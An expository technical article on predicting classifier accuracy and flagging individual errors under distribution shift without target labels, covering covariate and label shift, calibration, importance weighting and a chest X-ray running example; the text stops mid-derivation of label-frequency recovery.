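# Predicting classifier correctness under distribution shift without target labels: pointwise and aggregate methods

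## Judging a classifier on data without labels

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of categories. For example, one might classify a chest X-ray as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". Its developers train it on examples that already carry the correct category (the label), then test it on labelled examples they kept out of training. Its accuracy is the share of test examples it gets right. This is a fair forecast of its accuracy on new X-rays as long as they resemble the ones in the test.

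Problems start when the classifier is used at a second hospital, with different scanners and patients. This hospital has many films but no labels for them, since a label takes a radiologist's time or arrives weeks later with the final diagnosis. Guillory, Shankar and colleagues motivate their work with this case in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*. Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2024) point out in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* that for many deployed models the true labels come late or never. The hospital would still like to know how often the classifier is wrong on its films, and on which ones.

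### The set-up

Let x be an input (a film), y its true label, and f(x) the category that the classifier f picks. The 0-1 error on one film is 1 if f(x) differs from y and 0 otherwise. The error rate is the average of this error over many films, and accuracy is one minus the error rate. If f misclassifies 12 of 200 films, its error rate is 6% and its accuracy is 94%.

The first hospital's films and labels come from the source distribution S, the population of film-label pairs behind the training data. The second hospital's pairs follow the target distribution T. With p_S and p_T for the corresponding probabilities, the two error rates are

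err_S(f) = p_S( f(x) ≠ y)  and  err_T(f) = p_T( f(x) ≠ y).

Labelled source data give a direct estimate of err_S(f). The second hospital needs err_T(f), and there the y is missing.

A pointwise method predicts whether the classifier is correct on each target film, either as a yes-or-no verdict or as a probability. A radiologist could use these predictions to choose which films to reread. An aggregate method gives a single estimate of the classifier's accuracy or error on the whole batch, which would help someone decide whether to switch the system on. Averaging pointwise probabilities also gives an aggregate estimate, but that estimate alone doesn't show which films the classifier misread.

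Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, allow a method to use the classifier itself, labelled source data that the classifier did not see in training, and unlabelled inputs from the target. The aim is to estimate the accuracy of a fixed classifier f on T, whereas domain adaptation, a larger field, tries to change the classifier to improve its performance on T.

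Some methods need additional data. Guillory and colleagues, for instance, fit a regression on a collection of labelled datasets that have shifted from the source, but Garg and colleagues object that choosing such datasets well requires knowing the shift in advance. Buyers of a commercial product rarely get its training set, but they can use labelled films from a site where the product works as expected in place of the source data.

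### What happens to the old accuracy figure

Held-out accuracy is an average over the source distribution S. When the target distribution T differs from S, that average is over the wrong population, and collecting more held-out data from S only gives a more precise estimate of accuracy on S.

A classifier's accuracy on its original data can be far from its accuracy on new data. Guillory and colleagues measured this gap for twelve image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. On natural variants of ImageNet, such as sketches and video frames, the average gap was 23 percentage points. It was 33 points on synthetic corruptions and 87 on a set of photographs chosen to fool such classifiers. A better network reduced the gap only slightly on the natural variants, from 25 points for the old AlexNet to 22 for the much deeper ResNet-152.

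Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied a real X-ray version of the running case in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*. They gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of Indiana hospitals, and trained pneumonia classifiers on the X-rays from the first two sources. They evaluated the classifiers by AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random X-ray with pneumonia higher than a random one without it (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect).

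| Training films | AUC on held-out films from the same source | AUC elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | Mount Sinai 0.695; Indiana 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | NIH 0.717; Indiana 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | Indiana 0.815 |

Three of the five drops were statistically significant. The other two were for the single-source models on the Indiana films, but only 39 of those films showed pneumonia, too few to rule out a real loss.

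The model in the bottom row was tested carefully, but much of its 0.931 AUC probably came from recognising the hospital, which doesn't help in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai films and 1.2% of the NIH films, so ranking patients by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled data. A separate network identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai films, partly from the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. Zech and colleagues tested the effect by building training sets that differed only in how they split the pneumonia cases between the two hospitals. With equal pneumonia rates, the model scored 0.739 on films from the two training hospitals and 0.732 on films from Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on films from the training hospitals and 0.641 on films from Indiana.

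AUC and accuracy can also rank test sets differently. At thresholds set on each test set to catch 95% of pneumonia cases, the NIH-trained model had an accuracy of 25.5% on NIH films and 47.6% on Mount Sinai films, although its AUC was lower at Mount Sinai. Thresholds this low also flag most healthy patients, which reduced accuracy more at NIH because nearly every patient there was healthy.

### Covariate shift and label shift

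We can estimate the error on T from unlabelled films only if something about S also holds for T. Most work in the field makes one of two assumptions about what that is.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the probability of each label given the input does not: p_T(x) ≠ p_S(x) and p_T(y | x) = p_S(y | x). Suppose there are two kinds of film, those of younger patients, 2% of whom have pneumonia, and those of older patients, 10% of whom do. Younger patients make up 80% of the first hospital's patients and 30% of the second's. Prevalence is therefore 3.6% at the first hospital and 7.6% at the second, though the probability of pneumonia given the kind of film is the same at both. If the classifier misreads 5% of younger patients' films and 15% of older patients', its error rate rises from 7% at the first hospital to 12% at the second.

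Under label shift, the labels' frequencies change while the distribution of inputs within each label stays the same (p_T(y) ≠ p_S(y), but p_T(x | y) = p_S(x | y)). *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a pneumonia predictor trained in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease, and still running in January, when 5% of its predictions are positive. Pneumonia looks the same on film in both months, but a patient with the same film is more likely to have it in January. If a certain shadow appears in 90% of pneumonia films and 10% of the rest, a patient with the shadow has pneumonia with probability 0.9% when the prevalence is 0.1%, and 32% when it is 5%.

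The error rate also changes with prevalence. A classifier that misses 30% of pneumonia cases and wrongly flags 5% of healthy patients has an error of 5.3% at NIH's prevalence and 13.6% at Mount Sinai's, even though its error rate within each group is the same. Lipton and colleagues consider label shift the natural assumption in diagnosis because diseases cause symptoms, and an outbreak changes how many people are ill more than it changes their symptoms.

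Real shifts seldom fit either definition. Mount Sinai's patients were on average 16 years older than NIH's, and the images differed enough to identify the hospital, which makes a fixed p(x | y) doubtful. The software that labelled Mount Sinai's films from written reports also used a looser standard than the other sites, counting a case as positive whenever the radiologist raised pneumonia as a possibility. Identical films could therefore get different labels at different sites, so p(y | x) was not fixed either.

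### A detected shift is not a measured loss

Two-sample tests detect changes in the inputs well, but by themselves they don't establish whether a change harms the classifier's performance. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) reduces each source and target input to a few numbers, then tests the hypothesis that p_S(x) = p_T(x). The paper separates malignant shifts, which damage performance, from benign ones, which hardly affect it, but its heuristic for telling them apart requires somebody to label the most unusual target examples.

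A short formula explains why the test cannot do that job alone. Let ℓ be the 0-1 error on a pair (x, y), and let r = p_T(x, y) / p_S(x, y), the factor by which the shift makes that pair more or less common. Provided that T contains no pairs that are impossible under S, the error on T is the average of r·ℓ over S. Subtracting the source error gives the identity that Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, prove:

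err_T(f) − err_S(f) = E_S[(r − 1) · ℓ ].

Wherever the classifier is right, ℓ is zero and the term vanishes, so only the reweighting of its mistakes affects the error. A classifier with a 10% error at its original hospital will have a 20% error at the new hospital if every case it misreads is twice as common there, and a 5% error if every such case is half as common. If the shift only changes the mix within the 90% of cases that the classifier reads correctly, the error stays at 10%, even though a test may detect the shift with near certainty. Nobody can compute r from unlabelled films, because it depends on y.

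Nguyen and colleagues found such harmless shifts in real tabular data on hospital readmission, bank marketing and credit default. Several standard detectors separated source from target perfectly or almost perfectly, but accuracy rose by 2.3 points on the readmission data and fell by 4.4 and 2.8 points on the other two. The 4.4-point loss counts as benign only because the study set its threshold at 4.84 points. Their own detector, which they designed to detect harmful shifts, also flagged these datasets.

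Guan and Zhou (2026), in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, ran one frozen tumour classifier on tissue images from two new sites. By Mahalanobis distance, a common measure of shift, the first site lay about 130 times as far from the reference data as ordinary variation would put it, and the second about 270 times. AUC fell by roughly 0.25 at the first site but rose slightly at the second. Białek and colleagues note that an input monitor gives neither the direction nor the size of the change in performance. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, add that the same shift may come from new patients or from a fault in the data pipeline.

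### Confidence, calibration and temperature scaling

The classifier's own outputs are the other source of evidence. In the tumour study, average confidence fell at the site where performance collapsed and rose at the site where it held up. Two sites are weak evidence that confidence tracks performance, but many methods start from confidence.

A neural network computes a raw score, or logit, z_k for each category k. The softmax function turns these scores into positive numbers that sum to one:

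softmax(z)_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

The classifier predicts the category with the largest softmax value, and that value is its confidence, c(x). For example, logits of 3 for pneumonia and 1 for no pneumonia give softmax values of 0.88 and 0.12, so the classifier predicts pneumonia with confidence 0.88.

The formula does not guarantee that 0.88 is the true probability of being right. A classifier is calibrated if, among its predictions with confidence p, a fraction p are correct. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions at confidence 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. Miscalibration is usually measured by the expected calibration error, which sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its size. If a classifier has a mean confidence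 of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.85 on a bin of 60 films, and 0.70 for both on a bin of another 40, its calibration error is 0.6 × 0.10, or 6%.

If a classifier is calibrated on a dataset, its average confidence equals its accuracy on that dataset. This equality, called mean calibration, is a weaker property and does not imply calibration. For example, if a classifier assigns confidence 0.9 to 50 films and 0.7 to another 50, and classifies 40 correctly in each group, its mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.8, but it is overconfident on the first group and underconfident on the second.

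Modern networks tend to be overconfident. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, Guo and colleagues measured a calibration error of 4.85% for an old five-layer network and 16.53% for a far more accurate 110-layer one. They argue that once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, training can still lower the loss by raising the network's confidence.

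Temperature scaling, the standard fix, divides every logit by one positive number τ, the temperature, before the softmax. With τ = 2, the logits 3 and 1 become 1.5 and 0.5, and the confidence drops from 0.88 to 0.73. Developers choose the τ that gives the true labels in a held-out set the highest likelihood. In the 110-layer network, adjusting this one parameter cut the calibration error to 1.26%. Dividing by a positive number never changes which logit is largest, so predictions and accuracy stay the same. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that no other linear rescaling of the logits has this property. They also warn that if the classifier makes no mistakes on the held-out set, the best-fitting temperature is zero, which means total confidence in every prediction.

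The held-out labels come from S, however, so they calibrate the classifier only for S. Suppose that, among films given confidence 0.8, the classifier is right on 90% of those from standing patients and 70% of those taken at the bedside, and that the first hospital has equal numbers of each. Its accuracy on these films is then 80%, which matches its confidence perfectly. At a second hospital, where nine in ten such films are taken at the bedside, its accuracy is 72% at the same confidence. This is pure covariate shift, the mildest of the cases above, and Białek and colleagues observe that calibration error typically returns under it even after being completely removed on the source.

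## Two questions: which predictions are wrong, and how many

Once the source calibration fails, the second hospital can no longer use the classifier's confidence to tell how many films the classifier misreads, or which ones. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) state both problems in the same notation in *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles*, which lets us work out how far solving one also solves the other.

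### The two tasks

Let U be a batch of n target inputs x with their true labels y_x, and let U_X be the same inputs without the labels. The hospital has the classifier f, the labelled source data D and the unlabelled batch U_X. The accuracy of f on the batch is

acc(f, U) = (1/n) · Σ 1[ f(x) = y_x ],

where the sum runs over the batch and 1[·] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Unsupervised accuracy estimation, the aggregate task, asks for a number a that makes the estimation error |a − acc(f, U)| small.

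Error detection, the pointwise task, concerns the set of misclassified inputs,

W = { x in U_X : f(x) ≠ y_x }.

The method returns a set R of inputs whose predictions it flags as wrong. The aim is to make W △ R small. This set contains the missed errors (in W but not in R) and the false alarms (in R but not in W).

Both definitions refer to the batch at hand, whereas err_T(f) refers to the whole target distribution. A batch's error rate differs from err_T(f) by sampling noise. If the true accuracy on T is 80%, the standard deviation of accuracy is 1.3 percentage points for random batches of 1,000 films and 5.7 points for batches of 50. A perfect answer for a small batch can therefore be a poor forecast of accuracy on next month's films.

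### Missed errors minus false alarms

Any flagged set also gives an accuracy estimate: treat every unflagged prediction as correct, so that a = 1 − |R|/n. Let h be the number of errors that the method flags, m the number of missed errors and k the number of false alarms. Then |W| = h + m and |R| = h + k, so

a − acc(f, U) = (1 − |R|/n) − (1 − |W|/n) = (|W| − |R|)/n = (m − k)/n.

The estimate is too high when missed errors outnumber false alarms and too low in the opposite case. The h errors that the method finds do not affect how far off the estimate is.

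The number of wrong verdicts is m + k, and |m − k| can never exceed m + k. A method that gives the wrong verdict on 3% of inputs therefore estimates accuracy to within 3 points. The converse fails, because m and k can both be large and still cancel. Take a batch of 1,000 inputs, 200 of them misclassified, and two detectors:

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs flagged | 200 | 150 |
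| Flagged inputs that are wrong (h) | 40 | 150 |
| Missed errors (m) | 160 | 50 |
| False alarms (k) | 160 | 0 |
| Estimated accuracy (true value 80%) | 80% | 85% |
| F1 | 0.20 | 0.86 |

Detector A estimates the number of errors exactly. But a radiologist who rereads its 200 flagged films will find 40 errors, the number expected in 200 films picked at random, and correcting them would raise the accuracy from 80% to 84%. Detector B overestimates the accuracy by five points, yet all 150 films it flags are misclassified, and correcting them would raise the accuracy to 95%.

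The last row of the table combines two shares. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are wrong, h/|R|, and recall is the share of wrong inputs that the method flags, h/|W|. F1 is their harmonic mean, which simplifies to

F1 = 2h / (|R| + |W|).

Detector A has precision and recall of 0.20, while detector B has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.75. Since m + k = |R| + |W| − 2h, the share of wrong verdicts equals (1 − F1) times the sum of the flagged share and the error rate. The estimation error can't exceed this share. For detector B, the limit is 0.143 × (0.15 + 0.20) = 0.05, which equals its estimation error of five percentage points. For detector A, the limit is 0.80 × (0.20 + 0.20) = 0.32, or 32 percentage points, but its estimation error is zero.

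F1 depends on which class counts as positive. If correct predictions are the positive class, detector A's F1 becomes 0.80. F1 also rises with the classifier's error rate. If a classifier is wrong 75% of the time, flagging every input gives an F1 of 0.86, the same as detector B's. F1 therefore means little without the error rate, and comparing it across datasets with different error rates can mislead.

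Chen and colleagues' theoretical guarantee for their method shows the same asymmetry between the tasks. Under their conditions, false alarms are at most a certain fraction of the correct predictions, and missed errors are at most a certain fraction of the wrong ones. Their bound on W △ R adds these two limits, but their bound on the estimation error takes only the larger, because false alarms and missed errors partly cancel in the estimate.

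Their experiments also show this cancelling. On twelve pairs of Amazon review datasets, the better of their two versions estimated the accuracy of an ordinary network to within 1.8 points on average, but its average F1 for flagging wrong predictions was only 0.43. When a method flags about as many inputs as are wrong, F1 is roughly its precision, so more than half of the flags were probably false alarms. On iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs, the two versions had almost the same F1 (0.792 and 0.796) but estimation errors of 1.5 and 3.5 points.

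Garg and colleagues deliberately rely on missed errors and false alarms cancelling out. Their method, average thresholded confidence, estimates the error rate as the share of target inputs whose confidence score falls below a threshold. They set the threshold so that missed errors and false alarms are equal in number on source data, and the estimate is exact on the target if the two numbers are also equal there. They consider it unrealistic to expect any threshold to separate right from wrong predictions perfectly.

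### From verdicts to probabilities

Many methods give each input a score s(x), an estimated probability that the classifier is right there, instead of a verdict. The natural accuracy estimate is the average score, and the identity carries over:

a − acc(f, U) = (1/n) · [ Σ_wrong s(x) − Σ_right (1 − s(x)) ].

The sum of the scores over wrong predictions replaces the number of missed errors, and the sum of one minus the score over right predictions replaces the number of false alarms. Suppose a method gives all 1,000 inputs the score 0.8, and 200 of the predictions are wrong. The sums are 200 × 0.8 = 160 and 800 × 0.2 = 160, the same numbers as for detector A, and the estimate of 80% is again exact.

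This constant score has perfect mean calibration and is also calibrated in the full sense, because 80% of the predictions with score 0.8 are correct. But it doesn't help a radiologist decide which films to reread first. The usual measure of how well a score ranks correct predictions above wrong ones is the AUROC, the counterpart of the pneumonia classifiers' AUC. It is the probability that a random correct prediction has a higher score than a random wrong one, with ties counted as one half. A constant score therefore has an AUROC of 0.5.

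The earlier example helps separate these properties. The classifier correctly classifies 90% of films from standing patients and 70% of films taken at the bedside, so its accuracy on a batch with 500 of each is 80%.

| Score for standing / bedside films | Average score | Calibrated? | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 / 0.8 | 0.80 | yes | 0.50 |
| 0.9 / 0.7 | 0.80 | yes | 0.66 |
| 0.7 / 0.9 | 0.80 | no | 0.34 |
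| 0.5 / 0.3 | 0.40 | no | 0.66 |
| 1 if the prediction is right, 0 if wrong | 0.80 | yes | 1.00 |

With scores of 0.7 and 0.9, the estimated total is exact, but the radiologist checks the wrong pile first. Scores of 0.5 and 0.3 put the films in a useful order but underestimate accuracy by 40 points. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a good AUROC doesn't imply an accurate total, or the reverse.

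Only the bottom row gives knowledge of the individual case. Among films with a calibrated score of 0.9, the classifier misreads one in ten, and the score doesn't show which ones.

Finer scores can also keep the estimate of overall accuracy correct when the mix of films changes. If nine in ten films in the next batch come from the bedside, accuracy falls to 72%, as before. Scores of 0.7 for bedside films and 0.9 for the rest average 0.72 on the new batch, while the constant score stays at 0.80, even though both methods were calibrated on the old batch.

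*Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a shift in which the input distribution stays the same but random noise corrupts the target labels at the same rate for every input. If the classifier was perfect on the source and the noise changes 20% of the labels, every prediction has a 0.8 probability of being correct, so no method can identify the wrong ones better than by guessing. That probability is still enough to forecast overall accuracy, which on 1,000 inputs will fall within 2.5 points of 80% about 95% of the time.

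In another of the paper's examples, the classifier's probability of being right falls steadily along one feature of the input, x₂, as 1 − q·x₂. If x₂ is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and q is 0.4, accuracy is again 80%, but now some inputs are riskier than others. Even a method that gives every input its true probability of being classified correctly reaches an AUROC of only 0.71. A modest AUROC can therefore come from randomness in the labels as well as from a weakness of the method.

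### When a total does determine the parts

The number of wrong predictions doesn't generally identify which ones are wrong, but this limit depends on having only one total for one batch. Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, proves that, for two-class problems, a perfect accuracy estimator would yield a perfect calibrator, and vice versa.

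We can estimate accuracy with a calibration method by splitting the batch by predicted class, calibrating the classifier separately on each part, and averaging the probability that the predicted class is right. We can also calibrate the classifier with an accuracy estimator by applying the estimator to all films with the same score. If the classifier labels all of them pneumonia and the estimated accuracy is 70%, the calibrated probability of pneumonia for that score is 0.70. If it labels all of them healthy and the estimated accuracy is 95%, the probability of pneumonia is 0.05. Moreo's proof goes through a third task, estimating how common each class is, but it reduces to this argument for films that share a score.

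The proof needs an estimator that is exact on every subset of the batch, including single films. Accuracy on a single film is either 0 or 100%, so such an estimator would also be a perfect error detector. Detector A's total for the 1,000 inputs is exact, but it estimates 0% accuracy on the 200 inputs it flags and 100% on the 800 it passes, when the true accuracy is 80% on both. In practice, much of the difference between the two families is how small a group of inputs can be before its estimate becomes unreliable. A hospital that wants separate figures for bedside films or for one scanner needs estimates for groups larger than one film but smaller than the whole batch, and an evaluation on whole datasets doesn't show whether a method can provide them.

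### Errors across many datasets

Researchers usually test an aggregate method on many target datasets whose labels they hide from it. Garg and colleagues report the mean absolute error (MAE), the mean of |a − acc(f, U)| over the datasets. If a method's estimates are off by 1, 1, 1 and 17 points on four datasets, its MAE is 5 points. Some papers instead report the root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the mean of the squared errors. The RMSE gives more weight to large errors and is about 8.5 points in this example.

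Neither measure shows whether an estimate is too high or too low, although in a hospital overestimating accuracy is usually more dangerous than underestimating it. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, criticize several estimators because they do well on average but usually overestimate accuracy, and the overestimate grows as the true accuracy falls.

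Other studies report only how closely an indicator follows accuracy. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) compares twelve indicators by R², the share of the variation in accuracy across datasets that a fitted line explains. An estimate that is always 20 points too high has an R² of 1 and an MAE of 20. Several of the twelve, such as entropy, are not on the same scale as accuracy, so converting them into accuracy estimates requires labelled datasets to fit the line.

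### The published classification

Garg and colleagues first divided methods into pointwise and aggregate, and Rosenfeld and Garg repeated the division a year later with somewhat different lists. The distinction is sound, but several methods are in the wrong category.

Both papers count Deng and Zheng's *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?* (2020) as pointwise, but its regression predicts a classifier's accuracy on a whole dataset from a summary of the dataset's image features. Each training example is an entire dataset, and Deng and Zheng contrast this "dataset-based" problem with ordinary image classification. They judge individual predictions only in a baseline, which treats a prediction as correct if its confidence exceeds a fixed threshold. With the threshold at 0.7, the baseline's estimates were within 2.3 points of the true accuracy on three sets of photographs,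 but on a set of handwritten digits it estimated 43.6% when the true accuracy was 64.1%.

The same lists also include a related method by Deng, Gould and Zheng among the pointwise ones. It predicts a classifier's accuracy from how well a network can identify an image's angle of rotation. According to slides on the website of the machine-learning conference ICML, its purpose is to estimate accuracy on an unlabelled test set.

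*Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021) is a less clear case. Its method trains two networks on the same data with different random seeds and estimates the error rate as the share of inputs on which they disagree. Each disagreement could serve as a flag, but the paper's theorem covers only the total, averaged over training runs. Suppose each network misclassifies 200 of 1,000 inputs, and they make the same mistake on 100 of them. They then disagree on 200 inputs, which gives the correct error rate of 20%. But as flags for the first network's errors, these disagreements include 100 false alarms and miss 100 errors, for an F1 of 0.50. Garg and colleagues list the method as pointwise, while Rosenfeld and Garg leave it off both lists.

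Both lists include the method from *Estimating Generalization under Distribution Shifts via Domain-Invariant Representations* (Chuang, Torralba and Jegelka, 2020) as an aggregate method. The paper also has a section on error detection, which flags a prediction when a check model disagrees with it and reports F1 scores for the flags, so Chen and colleagues use the method as a baseline for both error detection and accuracy estimation. Average thresholded confidence, which Rosenfeld and Garg list as aggregate, also classifies each prediction as correct or incorrect, although Garg and colleagues test only the aggregate estimate.

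A more useful way to sort the methods is by what they output and by what their authors checked against labels:

| Method | Published as | Output for each input | Checked against labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and Zheng | pointwise | none | accuracy on whole datasets |
| Jiang and colleagues | pointwise | whether two networks disagree | error rate on whole datasets |
| Chen and colleagues | pointwise | whether the method flags it | accuracy and individual flags |
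| Chuang and colleagues | aggregate | whether the check model disagrees | error rate and individual flags |
| Garg and colleagues | aggregate | whether the score is above the threshold | accuracy on whole datasets |

The last column matters most to anyone who wants to act on single predictions. A method may output a verdict for each film, but testing only the total does not rule out verdicts as poor as detector A's.

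*Scoring Your Prediction on Unseen Data* (Chen, Zhang and Song, 2023) calls its method "sample-level" because a small network predicts whether the classifier is right on each image. It calls competing methods "dataset-level", including average thresholded confidence, even though the network takes that method's result for each image as an input. The paper reports only the RMSE of the estimated accuracy, which doesn't show how well the network identifies individual errors. For one of the two classifiers, most of the improvement came from adding the distance between the training set and the target dataset, which cut the RMSE from 6.11 to 2.92 points. That distance is the same for every image in a dataset, so by itself it can't help distinguish right predictions from wrong ones.

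Deng, Tu and colleagues classify indicators by the evidence they use: confidence, "dispersity" (how evenly the predictions spread over the categories), or both. This classification shows a difference among aggregate methods that the division into pointwise and aggregate does not. Average confidence combines contributions from single inputs, so each contribution can also serve as a pointwise score, though not necessarily a good one. Dispersity is a property of the whole batch and is not defined for a single input, so it cannot be turned into a pointwise method.

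Some papers use "pointwise" to refer to something other than a single input. When Rosenfeld and Garg write that earlier estimators lack pointwise trustworthiness, each "point" is an entire target distribution, and they mean that nobody can tell whether the estimate for that distribution is reliable. In *ODD*, Mishra and Liu (2025) use "point-wise" to mean "per hypothesis", or for one particular classifier. Their examples include average thresholded confidence and the confidence-based method of Guillory and colleagues, but Rosenfeld and Garg list both among the methods that make no pointwise prediction.

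## What unlabelled data can and cannot settle

Suppose the second hospital had unlimited films from both sites and every label from the first, so that it knew p_S(x, y) and p_T(x) exactly. It still couldn't compute the classifier's error rate on its own films or tell which ones the classifier misreads. Both depend on p_T(y | x), the probability of each label given a target film, which unlabelled films don't determine. The hospital has to assume something about how T differs from S, and two reasonable assumptions can give different answers for the same films.

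### One batch, two error rates

Suppose there are two kinds of film, A and B, which are equally common at the first hospital. The label y = 1 means pneumonia, which has probability 0.9 for films of kind A and 0.2 for films of kind B. The classifier predicts 1 for A and 0 for B, so its source error is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 15%. At the second hospital, 70% of the films are of kind A.

Under covariate shift, the label probabilities stay at 0.9 and 0.2, so the target error is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 13%.

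Under label shift, the mix of A and B within each label stays the same instead. At the first hospital, 55% of patients have pneumonia, and kind A makes up 0.45/0.55 = 82% of their films and 0.05/0.45 = 11% of the healthy patients' films. For A to make up 70% of all films at the second hospital, the pneumonia prevalence q there must satisfy 0.818q + 0.111(1 − q) = 0.7, which gives q = 0.833. The classifier misses the 18% of pneumonia films that are of kind B and wrongly flags the 11% of healthy films that are of kind A, so its error is 0.833 × 0.182 + 0.167 × 0.111 = 17%.

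| At the second hospital | Covariate shift | Label shift |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence of pneumonia | 69% | 83% |
| Chance of error at A | 10% | 3% |
| Chance of error at B | 20% | 50% |
| Overall error | 13% | 17% |

The classifier's accuracy is either two points higher than at the first hospital or two points lower, depending on which assumption holds. The estimates differ far more for single films. On a film of kind B, the classifier is right four times in five under covariate shift and about half the time under label shift. The overall estimates are closer because the chance of error under label shift is lower for A and higher for B, and these differences partly cancel.

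Unlabelled films can sometimes rule out label shift. A accounts for 11% of healthy films and 82% of pneumonia films, so if only prevalence changes, its overall share must stay between those figures. A share of 90% would refute the assumption. Covariate shift allows any share, and unlabelled films can't refute it unless they include kinds of film that the source lacks.

### Why no method works for every shift

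Garg and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Given full knowledge of p_S(x, y) and p_T(x), an assumption about the shift determines the accuracy of every classifier if and only if it determines p_T(y | x).

One direction is immediate, because anyone who knows the label probabilities can compute the chance of error on each input and average it. For the other direction, suppose that two candidate versions of the target label probabilities, p and p′, both fit the data in a two-class problem. Consider a classifier that predicts 0 wherever p makes label 1 more likely than p′ does, and 1 wherever p makes it less likely. At every input where the candidates differ, this classifier is more likely to be wrong under p than under p′. These differences all have the same sign, so they cannot cancel, and the overall error is higher under p. In the example, pneumonia is more likely at both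 A and B under label shift than under covariate shift, so the classifier calls every patient healthy. Its error equals the prevalence of pneumonia, which is 83% under label shift and 69% under covariate shift.

Therefore, no method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift. A method produces one estimate from the available data, but here the same data are consistent with errors of 13% and 17%, so the estimate must be wrong in at least one case. This also applies to methods with no stated assumption.

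More general shifts are harder to identify from unlabelled data. *Conformal Prediction under Exponential-Tilt Joint Shift* (2026) studies a family of shifts that can change inputs and labels together, and finds that different shifts in the family can produce exactly the same target inputs. An algorithm can still select one, for instance by penalising large changes, but the penalty provides no information about which shift occurred.

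### Reweighting the source data

Once the hospital has chosen an assumption, it can estimate the target error from the source labels, as the average of r·ℓ over S. Each assumption replaces the unknown ratio r = p_T(x, y) / p_S(x, y) with something simpler:

covariate shift: err_T(f) = E_S[ (p_T(x) / p_S(x)) · ℓ ]

label shift: err_T(f) = E_S[ (p_T(y) / p_S(y)) · ℓ ].

This technique is called importance weighting. In the example, the classifier's source errors are the healthy films of kind A (5% of all source films) and the pneumonia films of kind B (10%). If we assume covariate shift, the weights are 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 for kind A and 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 for kind B, and the estimated target error rate is 13%. If we assume label shift, the weights are 0.37 for healthy films and 1.51 for pneumonia films, and the estimate is 17%.

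With real images, nobody knows p_T(x) / p_S(x), but researchers often estimate it by training a second classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If the two samples are equally large and this classifier gives a film a 75% chance of coming from the target, the film's weight is 0.75/0.25 = 3. These ratios can also help recalibrate pointwise scores for the target.

*Mandoline* (Chen, Goel and colleagues, 2021) gives two reasons why such weights fail. The ratio is hard to estimate for high-dimensional inputs, and the source may contain few or no inputs like those in the target. Zech and colleagues' network, which recognised the hospital almost perfectly, illustrates the second problem. A second classifier that accurate gives nearly every source film a weight close to zero, so the estimate rests on the few source films that it could not easily distinguish from target films.

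The feature that separates the source and target samples may have nothing to do with the classifier's errors. In one of *Mandoline*'s examples, an irrelevant feature lies between 0 and 1 in the source and between −1 and 0 in the target. Every source input gets weight zero, so the estimate is zero whatever the true performance. Computing the weights without that feature solves the problem.

*Mandoline* therefore asks users to write "slicing functions", which are yes-or-no questions that they expect to capture how the inputs shift. For film reviews, one question might be whether the text contains the word "not". The method then compares how often each combination of answers occurs in the source and the target, and weights the source examples to match the target. Chen, Goel and colleagues prove that it is enough to weight on the properties that both shift and matter to the task. If users leave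 out one of these properties, the estimate is biased.

The gains from using slices depend on someone knowing what changed between the source and target data. In experiments, slices that captured the shift completely cut the estimation error by up to a factor of three compared with standard importance weighting, and noisy, incomplete slices cut it by up to a factor of two.

Garg and colleagues tested a version that needs no such knowledge because its only slice is the classifier's own confidence. After temperature scaling, its MAE was 2.3 points on Amazon reviews, 4.3 on satellite images and 10.1 on corrupted ImageNet photographs. When the target contained new subtypes of familiar categories, the MAE was 22 to 32 points, slightly higher than the MAE from averaging the confidences.

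This version works only if accuracy at each confidence level stays the same. It would fail on the earlier films from standing and bedside patients. Those films all had confidence 0.8, so weighting by confidence leaves the estimate at 80% no matter how many of them come from bedside patients.

### Recovering the label frequencies

Label shift requires only one weight per label, but the target label frequencies are unknown. Lipton and colleagues recover them from the classifier's predictions. If the films within each label keep the same distribution, so do the classifier's predictions on them. Its true positive rate (TPR, the share of pneumonia films it flags) and false positive rate (FPR, the share of healthy films it flags) therefore carry over from the source. The share of target films that it flags is q · TPR + (1 − q) · FPR, so

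q = (share flagged − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

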